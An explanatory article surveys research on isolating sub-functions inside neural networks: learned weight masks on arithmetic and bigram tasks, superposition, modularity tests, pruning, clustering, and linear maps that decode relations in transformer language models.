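# Isolating and separately training simple functions inside large neural networks

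## What it means to isolate a function inside a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each meant to bring the network's output closer to the desired one. Most networks are monolithic, which means that all the weights train together on all the data. A language model with a billion weights therefore learns grammar, arithmetic, French and the capitals of the world at the same time and in the same weights.

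Some of what a large neural network does is very simple. Matching countries to capitals, for example, takes a table of about two hundred rows. A simple input-output mapping like this, which contributes to what the network does, is called a sub-function. A module is a part of the network that carries out one sub-function and little else. Whether modules exist in networks that nobody designed to have them is an empirical question. It matters in practice because a module that can be cut out might take little compute to run, and it might be possible to train it without training the rest of the network.

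### One sentence through a transformer

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer as the dominant design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which examines how networks compute their outputs, therefore mainly study transformers.

Given the words "The capital of France is", the network splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored vector (a list of numbers, often a thousand or more) for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains attention heads and a block of neurons called an MLP. Attention heads copy information between positions, so a head at "is" might copy information from "France". The MLP then works on each position separately.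 Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. After the last layer, the network uses the final vector at "is" to score every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should get the highest score.

The weights are the same for every sentence. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular sentence, so replacing "France" with "Italy" changes the activations.

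In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) measured how quickly the stream shifts from representing the current token to predicting the next one. In GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model with 774 million weights, the typical rotation between the stream and the next-token output falls from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees in the first layer.

### Taking parts out

A component is any removable part of the network, such as a weight, a neuron, an attention head or a layer. Ablation means removing a component, or fixing its output at an average value, to see what changes. A circuit is a set of components and connections that preserves a chosen behaviour when researchers ablate everything else.

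To say which components stay, researchers write a mask, a list of ones and zeros. Nobody can try every mask on a billion weights, so Chang and Bergen let training find one. They froze the model's weights and attached to each an adjustable number between 0 and 1 that multiplies it. They then adjusted only these numbers, so as to minimise

loss = (mismatch with the target behaviour) + λ × (average mask value).

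The second term penalises every weight kept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. As training goes on, the method forces each number in the mask towards 0 or 1. The target function was bigram prediction, guessing the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, an openly available language model, a mask that kept 0.17% of the weights (excluding those that convert tokens to vectors and back) gave predictions whose errors correlated at 0.959 with those of a true bigram table.

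Unlike masking, which is reversible, pruning permanently deletes components to make the network smaller. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) score each component by the average change in the network's error on a chosen task when they ablate it, and delete the lowest scorers first. Pruning usually does some damage, which recovery training, a further round of training on what remains, is meant to repair. Distillation instead trains a separate, small network to copy the output probabilities of a larger one, without reusing any part of the larger network.

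### Why single neurons make poor modules

A single neuron is usually a poor candidate for a module, even though the architecture already supplies neurons as separate units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is about France", that the network represents as a direction in its activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to draw. Their network compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then approximates the original list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b),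 where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is an adjustable offset.

Suppose a network has only two dimensions to represent three equally important and equally rare features. The best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and b equal to zero. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the network stores (1, 0). The dot products of this vector with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into the correct output, 1, 0, 0. When the first two features are both present at strength 1, the output is 0.5, 0.5, 0, so the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are present at strength 1, their vectors cancel and the output is zero for every feature.

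The scheme is therefore useful only if features rarely appear together. If each one appears independently in 5% of inputs, about 5% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each appears in half of all inputs, that share is 57%. Elhage and colleagues saw a corresponding shift when they trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when features were always present, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

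Deleting the first coordinate removes feature one but also weakens the other two to three-quarters strength. Deleting the second leaves feature one untouched but makes features two and three impossible to tell apart. Each feature in this network has a definite direction, but no coordinate corresponds to just one feature.

Neither the toy network nor the residual stream favours one set of axes over another. Neurons in an MLP are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which somewhat encourages features to line up with neurons. Superposition works against this alignment. Spaces with many dimensions have room for vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than they have dimensions, so a large network could represent far more than three features for every two neurons. However, Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise from the toy geometry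 to real networks.

### Wiring and function

Groups of neurons might succeed where single neurons fail, but a group can be modular in structure or in function. A group is structurally modular if its neurons have dense connections to each other and few to the rest of the network, which one can measure from the weights alone. It is functionally modular if it does one job, which one can establish only by observing activations or ablating parts of the network. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) describes the relation between the two as unclear.

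Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested that relation by fixing the wiring themselves. They built networks from two densely connected groups of 25 neurons, showed each group its own handwritten digit, and set a task in which the correct answer is one of the two digits. Which one depends on whether both are odd or both even, or one of each. Each group can thus read its own digit alone and needs only a single bit from its neighbour. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that actually exist, which fixes a standard measure of structural modularity:

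Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p).

Q is 0 when everything connects to everything and approaches 0.5 as the groups separate. A value of 0.4 means that about 89% of the possible cross-connections are missing, which most people would call very modular. Even above 0.4, the groups specialised only weakly in their own digits on three measures. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), an earlier version of the work with larger groups, found that two of the three measures began to rise only when fewer than 1 in 100 of the cross-connections remained.

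These are tiny networks on an artificial task, so the thresholds will not transfer. But the result shows that a network's wiring can look modular while its functions remain mixed. Isolating a function depends on functional modularity, and the wiring gives at most a hint about where to look.

### Four tests

A part of a network is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives with that part alone, and necessary if the behaviour fails without it. Chang and Bergen point out that a part can easily meet one condition without the other. A part that performs one step of a longer calculation is necessary but not sufficient, while one of two redundant copies is sufficient but not necessary. They also note that the whole network is trivially both necessary and sufficient for everything it does.

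Isolating a function therefore also requires specificity, the degree to which removing a part harms one behaviour and spares others. The following example, with invented accuracies, shows how a part can pass the first two tests and fail this one. Suppose a network answers questions about capitals and also adds small numbers, and someone has found a part, P, that seems to hold the capitals.

| Condition | Capitals | Addition |
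|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 96% | 94% |
| Only P kept | 93% | 11% |
| P removed | 4% | 19% |
| Random part of the same size removed | 95% | 93% |

P is both sufficient and necessary for capitals. The random control shows that not every cut of this size does this damage. But removing P also lowers addition accuracy from 94% to 19%. P cannot add by itself, so it presumably contains some step that both tasks use, such as identifying what is being asked, while the other steps of addition happen elsewhere. A researcher who measured only capitals would have concluded that P is a module for capitals, which would have been justified if addition had stayed at 92% with P removed.

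The bigram subnetwork produces bigram predictions on its own. Removing it from the full model does drastic damage, while removing a random part of the same size does almost none. The damage extends to far more than bigram prediction, because the remaining model just repeats a single frequent token. Chang and Bergen therefore present the subnetwork as a core on which other circuits build.

When training chooses the mask, finding a subnetwork sufficient for a function doesn't prove that the original network had that function, because the training can create it. Béna and Goodman warn in their earlier paper that trained masks find working subnetworks even in networks with random weights, though they checked that their own masks did substantially better in trained networks. For bigrams, however, with no penalty for keeping weights, Chang and Bergen reached a correlation of 0.987 in the trained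 Pythia 1B and 0.986 in a copy where everything was random except the weights that convert tokens to vectors and back. The case for the bigram subnetwork therefore depends on the damage its removal causes and on its resemblance to the full model's internal activity.

Whether part of a network counts as necessary depends on how researchers remove it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) splits an ablation into six choices, one of which is whether to replace an activation with zero, an average, noise or its value on another input. Using an average is popular, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports the objection that this can push a network into unfamiliar states and erase variation that it relies on. Redundancy is another difficulty. Barez and colleagues list among the field's limitations that an analysis can find a real causal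 pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

The last test is total cost, and it has to include any large network needed to find the part. Each of Chang and Bergen's masks took between four and twelve hours on one graphics processor, which is cheap, but only because somebody had already trained the models. Let L be the cost of training the large network, s the cost of the search, r the cost of any recovery training, and d the cost of training a small network directly on the sub-function. If the same large network yields k functions of similar cost, isolating them saves money only when

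L/k + s + r < d.

For a table of capitals, d is tiny, so L would have to be divided among an enormous number of functions or treated as money already spent for other reasons. The comparison changes if direct training fails, as Michaud and colleagues found it did for one artificial task within their training budget.

### Two pictures of a trained network

Whether any part could pass all four tests depends on what a trained network consists of, and Michaud and colleagues end their paper with two opposed answers. A network's apparent generality may come from a large and diverse collection of task-specific circuits, in which case it should in principle be possible to make a competent specialist by moving the relevant circuits into a smaller network. Or it may come from "a single unified algorithm", in which case a narrow system as strong as a general one could be hard to make at all.

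In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weights into simple pieces. They assume a version of the first picture, in which a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, because otherwise it would have no separable parts to find.

If the first picture is right, the network should contain small parts whose removal destroys one behaviour and affects little else. If the second is right, removing enough to destroy one skill should damage most of the others. A network could also fall between the two, with many specialised mechanisms that all pass through a few shared steps, as in the invented example. Finding a separable part is stronger evidence than failing to find one. The three features in the triangle are distinct, yet deleting either coordinate harms at least two of them. A search limited to single neurons would find no separable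 parts there, so a failed search counts against modules only if it also covered directions that no single neuron represents.

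## Weight masks on small networks trained on arithmetic

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber made what they describe as the first attempt to identify a network's modules by function. Earlier researchers had grouped neurons by their connections or activations. Csordás and colleagues instead started from a function and searched for the weights that carry it out. They searched for weights rather than neurons because a neuron can only pass on signals for two functions while separate weights do the computing for each.

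They looked for two properties, specialisation and reuse. A network specialises if it uses different weights for different functions. It reuses weights if it applies the same ones whenever it performs the same function, as a programmer writes one addition routine and calls it wherever a program needs a sum.

### How to learn a mask

As in Chang and Bergen's method, the network's trained weights stay frozen. Each weight gets an adjustable number, its logit l, and the mask keeps the weight with probability σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ), the sigmoid function. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Every logit starts at 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.9.

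A mask with values between 0 and 1 could rescale the weights, and that might change the function the network computes. Csordás and colleagues therefore sample strictly binary masks during training. For each weight they draw two random numbers, U₁ and U₂, uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute

s = σ(l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)).

This formula is called the Gumbel-sigmoid. If s is above 0.5, the weight stays, and otherwise it counts as zero. For a weight with a logit of 2.2, s is 0.90 if both draws are 0.5, so the weight stays. If U₁ is 0.02 and U₂ is 0.9, s is 0.20 and the weight counts as zero. s exceeds 0.5 exactly when U₁ is greater than U₂ raised to the power eˡ. This happens with probability 1 − 1/(eˡ + 1), which equals σ(l), the intended probability of keeping the weight.

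The hard cut at 0.5 makes the logits difficult to train. Training adjusts each logit according to how a tiny change in it would change the error, but a tiny change almost never flips a weight from kept to dropped. The straight-through estimator avoids this problem by using the binary value to compute the network's output, while calculating the adjustments as if that value had been the smooth number s.

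The logits then change so as to minimise

loss = (error on the target function) + α × (sum of the logits).

The second term discourages keeping weights, as in Chang and Bergen's loss. If α is too small, the mask keeps unnecessary weights, and two modules can seem to overlap more than they do. If α is too large, the mask loses essential weights. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the whole task, raising α until accuracy starts to fall, and then lowering it slightly.

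At the end, they keep every weight whose probability is above 0.5 and delete the rest. They also test the inverted mask, which deletes the weights that the normal mask keeps. The normal mask shows whether the part is sufficient, and the inverted mask shows whether it is necessary. The damage that the inverted mask does to other functions shows how specific the part is.

### Adding and multiplying

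Csordás and colleagues tested specialisation by training networks to add or multiply two two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Each digit switches on one of ten inputs, and two further inputs specify the operation. Both operations use the same inputs and outputs, so the layout encourages them to share weights.

One was a feedforward network, in which signals pass once through five layers of 2,000 neurons. The other was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one time step to the next. After training the networks, the researchers learned one mask from addition examples alone and another from multiplication examples alone. The table gives the accuracies in per cent; guessing would score about 1%.

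| Weights kept | Feedforward, addition | Feedforward, multiplication | LSTM, addition | LSTM, multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition mask | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| All but the addition mask | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| Multiplication mask | 1 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| All but the multiplication mask | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

With either mask applied, a network can perform that mask's operation but not the other. With only the addition mask in place, the feedforward network tends to add even when the input specifies multiplication. The masked LSTM instead tends to output numbers that are neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations are more intertwined.

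The inverted masks separate the two operations less cleanly. Removing the addition weights from the feedforward network lowers addition by 87 points and multiplication by 31. Removing the multiplication weights ruins both, perhaps partly because there are 3.8 times as many of them. In the LSTM, removing either set ruins both. Of the four parts in the table, only the feedforward network's addition weights come close to being a module. Csordás and colleagues found that the two masks overlap most in the input and output layers and less in between. They conclude that networks have some bias towards specialising, but concede that the separation is limited.

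### Working parts in random networks

The perfect scores under the normal masks are weaker evidence than they look, because training a mask can create a function, as it did in the largely random copy of Pythia 1B. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network? (2019)* reports that even a large network whose weights were all random and untrained contained a subnetwork that matched ResNet-34, a standard trained network, at recognizing ImageNet photographs.

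The same thing happens in transformers. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) took one layer of random weights and applied a different mask to it for each layer they needed. With pretrained word embeddings, the masked network reached 98% of the score of a small trained transformer on one translation benchmark.

Csordás and colleagues knew that Zhou and colleagues had already obtained a result of this kind while studying lottery tickets (sparse subnetworks that train well on their own). They reply that training has already tuned a network's parts to its task, so the easiest way for a mask to score well is to select the part that already does the job. They add that Zhou's masks worked less well on harder tasks, but the successes on ImageNet and translation greatly weaken that point.

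They also tested whether the mask had assembled a new way of computing the function by masking only the early layers, then only the later ones. If it had, the masked half should no longer work with the unmasked half, and accuracy should collapse. In almost every case, accuracy fell only slightly. The exception was a large feedforward network with its early layers masked, though a smaller version of that network behaved like the rest.

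This is reassuring but indirect. Training masks on networks that have never learned the task and comparing the results is a more direct control. The objection applies less to the inverted masks, because no training optimises the weights that remain after a removal.

### Adding twice

To test whether a network reuses functions, Csordás and colleagues gave it four numbers, a, b, c and d, and trained it to output a + b and c + d. Each sum had its own inputs and outputs, but the operation and the range of numbers were the same, so one adder could have computed both. The feedforward network received one pair at a time because it could not use a single adder for both sums at once.

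| Weights kept | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All but the mask for a + b | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Mask for c + d | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All but the mask for c + d | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

Unlike the multiplication weights, these parts pass the tests. Deleting the LSTM's weights for one sum destroys its ability to compute that sum but barely affects the other, so the network has learned addition twice, in separate places.

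To check whether the method could detect sharing, they copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so that the middle layers' inputs did not indicate which of the two sums was being computed. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

Another check gave a result the researchers could not explain. When they left the feedforward network's input and output layers unmasked and removed one sum's weights only from the middle layers, accuracy stayed at around 90% on both sums, including the one whose weights they had removed. They suggest that the middle layers contain several subnetworks, each able to do the task fairly well. Whether a part looks necessary can therefore depend on what else the experimenter removes with it.

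Csordás and colleagues argue that a network can learn the same function twice because moving information unchanged is hard to learn. To use one adder for both pairs, the network would have to bring c and d to the place where a and b already arrive, in the same format, but in an ordinary network the same weights have to both move information and transform it. On their account, two functions share weights mainly when they share inputs and outputs, regardless of how similar the functions are.

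Transformers have attention heads to move information, so a transformer could use one multiplier for both products in a × b + c × d, computing them side by side in the same layer. But in a × b × c, the second multiplication depends on the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights.

They found the same tendency when a network learned a series of tasks in turn. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a new fixed order. A new first layer could undo the shuffling, so the other layers could stay the same. They reset the first layer for every task to make this easy. The tasks shared less than 20% of the weights while the network had free capacity, and shared more only as that capacity ran out.

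### Commands, equations and photographs

SCAN is an artificial language of commands, such as "jump twice", which a network translates into actions, such as JUMP JUMP. Networks often fail when the test commands combine familiar words in new ways. One explanation is that they have learned the rules but not that the rules apply to a new word. Csordás and colleagues tried to exclude this explanation by first training an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of combinations. They then trained masks on a restricted set, for instance one in which "jump" appears only by itself while other verbs appear in combinations. If the network had separate rules for "twice" and "jump", masks trained on the restricted set should preserve both.

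Accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had deleted almost half the weights for the action JUMP, so those weights apparently served only commands that combined "jump" with something else. The masked networks still did better than networks trained on the restricted set alone, so they had kept some general knowledge. The full network could also contain a general rule that the mask missed, because the penalty on every weight kept may favor a simpler shortcut that works only on the restricted set.

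Csordás and colleagues found a similar result on the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school problems in text form. They trained transformers on five kinds of problem, including sorting and differentiation, at three levels of difficulty. Masks learned from the easy problems lowered accuracy on the hard ones, although the same rules govern both. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the hard set contains some easy problems.

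Image recognition was a harder place to look for modules, since classes such as cats and dogs ought to share many features. The researchers trained a mask on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and compared it with a mask trained on all ten. They kept the missing class's connections in the final layer, so any loss of accuracy on that class had to come from the layers that detect features. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a simple network and by almost 100% in the much deeper ResNet-110, with only small losses on the other classes. When the weights specific to aeroplanes were removed, the network tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

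### Clustering and pruning

Clustering, unlike learning a mask, doesn't require a researcher to name the function in advance. Filan and colleagues treated a network as a graph, with neurons as points linked by their weights, and divided it into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. Hod, Filan and colleagues later extended the method in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) and asked whether the groups perform specific functions. They also tried linking neurons whose activations rise and fall together.

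Each cluster of neurons was compared with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group is important if removing it lowers the network's accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same features of the input. The clusters were highly important more often than chance would predict, though not always more important on average. They were reliably more coherent than random groups, except when the feature was the image's class. Csordás and colleagues, however, found weights that served single classes. The results may differ because two classes can use the same neurons through different weights.

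Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, tried to make a network's wiring more informative. They began with small logical functions whose structure they knew. In one, two of the outputs depend only on two of the inputs, and the other two outputs depend only on the remaining inputs. They measured the strength of every path from input to output by multiplying the weights along it. The separation was visible in trained networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), but the wiring looked mixed in those with two or three.

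They then deleted neurons a few at a time, retraining after each round, until the network could no longer match its original accuracy. They pruned individual connections the same way, then grouped the remaining neurons. On a task of recognising two handwritten digits side by side, this produced two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. On a task with several stages, it usually recovered the final stage, but the middle layers often merged into one block. For the logical functions, the recovered hierarchy also depended on the network's depth.

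The procedure shows that a task has a modular solution and that pruning can lead a network to that solution. It doesn't show that the original network was modular, because the network retrains throughout. In the finished networks, several later parts use the output of one earlier part, which is a kind of reuse. Patil and colleagues distinguish this from applying one operation to different inputs. Citing Csordás and colleagues, they accept that networks have to learn such an operation afresh each time.

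### Subroutines inside a single task

Addition and multiplication were separate tasks, each with its own examples. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for the steps inside a single task. They trained networks to pick out which of four images broke a rule. In one version, the rule was that two shapes must touch, with one inside the other. A network could solve this with separate detectors for "inside" and "touching", or with a stored template for the combination.

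They learned a mask for each detector and tested it on two sets of examples. In one set the odd image broke only the "inside" condition, and in the other only the "touching" condition. A module for "inside" should do well only on the "inside" examples, and removing it should reduce performance mostly on those examples. They ran similar tests on the number of shapes, and on whether words in a sentence are singular or plural. The sentence tests used BERT-Small, a four-layer language model.

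The masked subnetworks always did better on their own condition, but removing them gave mixed results. ResNet-50, an image network, had separable parts for both "inside" and "number" when it trained on that pair. When it trained on "number" and "touching", only the part for "touching" was cleanly separable. In two of their three networks, the masks for "touching" kept over ten times as many weights as the masks for "number", although Lepori and colleagues describe the part for "touching" as small and the one for "number" as diffuse. The network may instead have several ways to count, so that a small part is enough for counting but not necessary.

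Lepori and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure on networks with random weights, a control that the earlier work lacked. Béna and Goodman had made such a comparison in 2021, but only of how well the masked networks performed. Lepori and colleagues also compared the effects of removing the subnetworks, which turned out to matter more. Masks on random networks also produced subnetworks that favoured one condition over the other. In ResNet-50, these subnetworks' scores did not differ significantly between trained and random networks for any of the six functions tested.

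Across ResNet-50 and BERT-Small, deleting the chosen weights produced a significantly different pattern of damage in trained networks than in random ones for seven of the ten functions. The three exceptions were "inside" and "touching" in the networks trained on that pair, and "number" in the networks trained on "number" and "touching". In a random ResNet-50, the deletion reduced every score to chance. In a random BERT-Small, it often harmed the function it should have spared more than the one it should have removed.

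The comparison somewhat favours the trained networks. Lepori and colleagues tried many settings for each mask and kept those that gave the most modular result on a validation set when the subnetwork was removed. They then reused these settings on the random networks without searching again. The evidence is also narrow, because a vision transformer never learned any of the image tasks well enough to test.

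The work by Lepori and colleagues still supports the earlier finding of specialisation and extends it to parts of a single task. BERT-Small separated its functions more consistently when it had first been trained on general text, but the image networks showed no comparable benefit from pretraining. Lepori and colleagues did not test whether a network reuses one part in several places, so the evidence against reuse still comes mainly from the 2020 experiments on small networks.

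Later researchers, including Chang and Bergen in their bigram work, applied learned masks to larger language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* masks whole nodes instead of single weights.

Isolating these functions did not save computation. Lepori and colleagues estimated that each experiment took about one hour on one GPU, but they tried 24 settings for every function in every network, so the full search took about 2,448 GPU-hours. Training a new network to detect whether one shape lies inside another would almost certainly have taken less computation than finding that detector in a network that already had it.

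## Linear functions that stand for relations in language models

A mask isolates a function by selecting weights. Researchers can instead look for a simple formula that gives the same answers as the network to one kind of question, such as which city is a country's capital. If such a formula exists, the network's behaviour on that kind of question is simple, even if the weights that produce it are spread across many layers.

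A fact of this kind has a subject, a relation and an object. In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the subject is Miles Davis, the relation is "plays the instrument" and the object is the trumpet. For a fixed relation, the facts form a function from subjects to objects.

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. They learned the vectors and matrices together from example facts, so that multiplying a subject's vector by a relation's matrix would give approximately the object's vector. In *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (2001), they reported that the method inferred missing facts on a task about family relationships better than any previously published method. They designed their system to be linear, but a language model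 is trained only to predict the next token and need not represent relations linearly.

### From a network to a formula

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps in ordinary language models. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the residual stream at the last token of the subject, "Miles Davis", after some middle layer. Let o be the residual stream at the last token of the prompt after the last layer, from which the network predicts "trumpet". The attention heads and MLPs in between compute o from s, and for a fixed relation we can write their combined effect as o = F(s).

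F is not linear, but a smooth function is nearly linear close to any given point. Near a reference subject s₁,

F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁).

J₁ is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each number in o changes as each number in s changes. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives J₁s plus a constant vector, F(s₁) − J₁s₁. A function that multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant is called affine.

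A formula built from one subject might work only for very similar subjects. Hernandez and colleagues therefore averaged over eight:

W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ.

If F is close to linear across the whole relation, the eight Jacobians will be similar, and their average should also work for new subjects. Each of the eight prompts began with the other seven facts as examples, which made the network more likely to give the intended kind of answer.

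The resulting map pointed in roughly the right direction but underestimated how much o changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to layer normalisation, an operation that rescales the stream before a layer reads it. Between pairs of real subjects, the output changed about 2.5 times as fast as W predicted for athletes' sports, and 4.2 times as fast for capitals. They corrected for this with a constant β, so that the final map is

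R(s) = βWs + b.

They set β once for each language model. For GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights and their main subject, it was 2.25.

They judged each map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full network give the same top token. It measures agreement with the network and not with the truth, although Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the network gets right. Causality measures whether the map can be used to change the network's answer. Suppose the network gives o for subject s and o′ for another subject s′. If o = Ws + b and o′ = Ws′ + b, subtracting one from the other removes b, and the change that turns s into s′ is

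Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o).

They added Δs to s, ran the remaining layers as usual, and counted the edit as a success if the network's top prediction became the new object. The exact formula also divides by β, but they left that out because larger edits worked better. They inverted only the strongest directions in W, because a full inverse magnifies the weak and noisy ones.

### An example with two numbers

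Suppose vectors contain only two numbers and the network computes F(x, y) = (x², 2y). The first output is the score for "trumpet" and the second is the score for "guitar". The reference subjects are (1, 1) and (3, 1).

The Jacobian of this function multiplies a small change in x by 2x and a small change in y by 2. At (1, 1) the two factors are 2 and 2, and at (3, 1) they are 6 and 2, so W multiplies x by 4 and y by 2. The constant at (1, 1) is (1, 2) − (2, 2) = (−1, 0), and at (3, 1) it is (9, 2) − (18, 2) = (−9, 0). Their average is (−5, 0). With β equal to 1, the map is

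R(x, y) = (4x − 5, 2y).

For a new subject at (2, 1), the map gives (3, 2) and the network gives (4, 2), so both predict "trumpet". For a subject at (4, 6), the map gives (11, 12) and predicts "guitar", while the network gives (16, 12) and predicts "trumpet". The map matches the network's prediction on one of these two subjects, so its faithfulness on them is 50%.

An edit can change the network's answer for the subject at (2, 1) to "guitar". It uses a guitarist at (1, 3), for whom the network's output is (1, 6). Subtracting the original subject's output from the guitarist's gives (1, 6) − (4, 2) = (−3, 4). The inverse of W divides these coordinates by 4 and 2, so Δs = (−0.75, 2) and the edited subject is (1.25, 3). The network's output is now about (1.6, 6), and its answer is "guitar". The edit works even though the map is only approximately right, because the network's own function produces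 the final answer.

### Forty-seven relations

Hernandez and colleagues assembled more than 10,000 facts covering 47 relations. Of the relations, 26 are factual, 8 concern common sense (such as the colour of a fruit), 6 are linguistic (such as past tenses), and 7 concern biases (such as the gender a model associates with an occupation). They repeated each measurement 24 times with different sets of eight examples, and for each relation they chose the layer that gave the best causality.

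For 48% of the relations, they found maps whose output matched GPT-J's for most subjects. The table shows four relations, and each range covers two to four wordings of the prompt.

| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative of an adjective | 92–93% | 96–97% |
| Capital of a country | 84–87% | 92–94% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 78–81% | 90% |
| Person's occupation | 41–46% | 55–58% |

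Linear methods failed almost completely on some relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers for more than 6% of them, whichever layer supplied the subject vector. The worst results were mostly for relations whose objects are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the network to encode them linearly at a single layer.

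Averaged over relations, faithfulness was 59% and causality 81%. Maps with high faithfulness also tended to have high causality (correlation 0.84). Causality is probably higher because, as in the example, an edit only has to move the subject vector far enough for the real network to produce the intended answer. The edits worked about as well as replacing s with the other subject's vector, which is the best that such an edit could be expected to do.

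Simpler formulas did worse in all four groups of relations. The identity baseline reads a token directly from s, as if s were already the output. The translation baseline only adds the average difference between o and s to s. Both had low faithfulness, so Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the map needs the matrix and the constant.

They also fitted a matrix by linear regression to the same eight examples, and it too was less faithful than their map. This comparison is weak evidence about regression in general. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so the matrix has about 16.8 million entries. Eight pairs of vectors leave most of those entries undetermined, while each Jacobian supplies all of them.

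### A function without weights of its own

The map for capitals does in one step what many layers do together, but its input is a subject vector to which earlier layers have already added information about the subject. By the middle of the network, the vector for Miles Davis includes the facts that he plays the trumpet and was born in Alton, Illinois. When Hernandez and colleagues applied the method to the subject's initial vector, before any layer had processed it, faithfulness was low. The earlier layers therefore do much of the work of recalling the fact.

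This enrichment does not seem to depend on the question. Maps built from full prompts did similarly well on subject vectors from prompts that contained only the subject's name. The subject vector can also hold a fact that the network does not output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that twice stated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the same sentence a third time. GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time, while the map, applied at the last mention of the subject, did so 54% of the time.

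The layer that the subject vector comes from also matters. For athletes' sports, the map worked with vectors from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J, but its faithfulness fell sharply after that. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the later layers discard information about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. When they removed the words between subject and object, so that the object was the next word, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

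The four tests do not fit such a map well. The early layers, the map and the final scoring of tokens are together sufficient for the relations on which the map works well. But the map is a recovered function added to the network, not a module within it. GPT-J has no corresponding part to delete, so one cannot test whether the map is necessary.

The causality edit comes closest to a test of necessity, since it shows that the network uses the same directions in s as the map. It is much weaker evidence of specificity. A specific edit to Miles Davis's instrument would leave his birthplace unchanged, but Hernandez and colleagues checked for side effects only by reading the text that followed. For instance, after they changed Siri's creator from Apple to Google, GPT-J continued fluently and mentioned Google Maps. The edit also changes an activation for a single prompt, whereas editing the weights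 at a located layer makes a lasting change.

### Relations that are more linear than they seemed

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested whether the map always needs its constant. Their word pairs covered morphology (the forms of words, such as plurals), meanings and facts. Without the constant, the matrix alone matched GPT-J's output 90% of the time on 14 morphological relations, against 95% for the full map. On the other relations, it matched 40% of the time, against 61%. So for morphology, the language model comes close to the pure matrix multiplication that Paccanaro and Hinton built into their network.

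The result was less clear in other languages. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone matched the output of Meta's Llama-7b 56% of the time, and the full map matched it 68% of the time. That gap was still much smaller than the one for the colours of things, where the scores were 19% and 70%. Xia and Kalita did not test causality.

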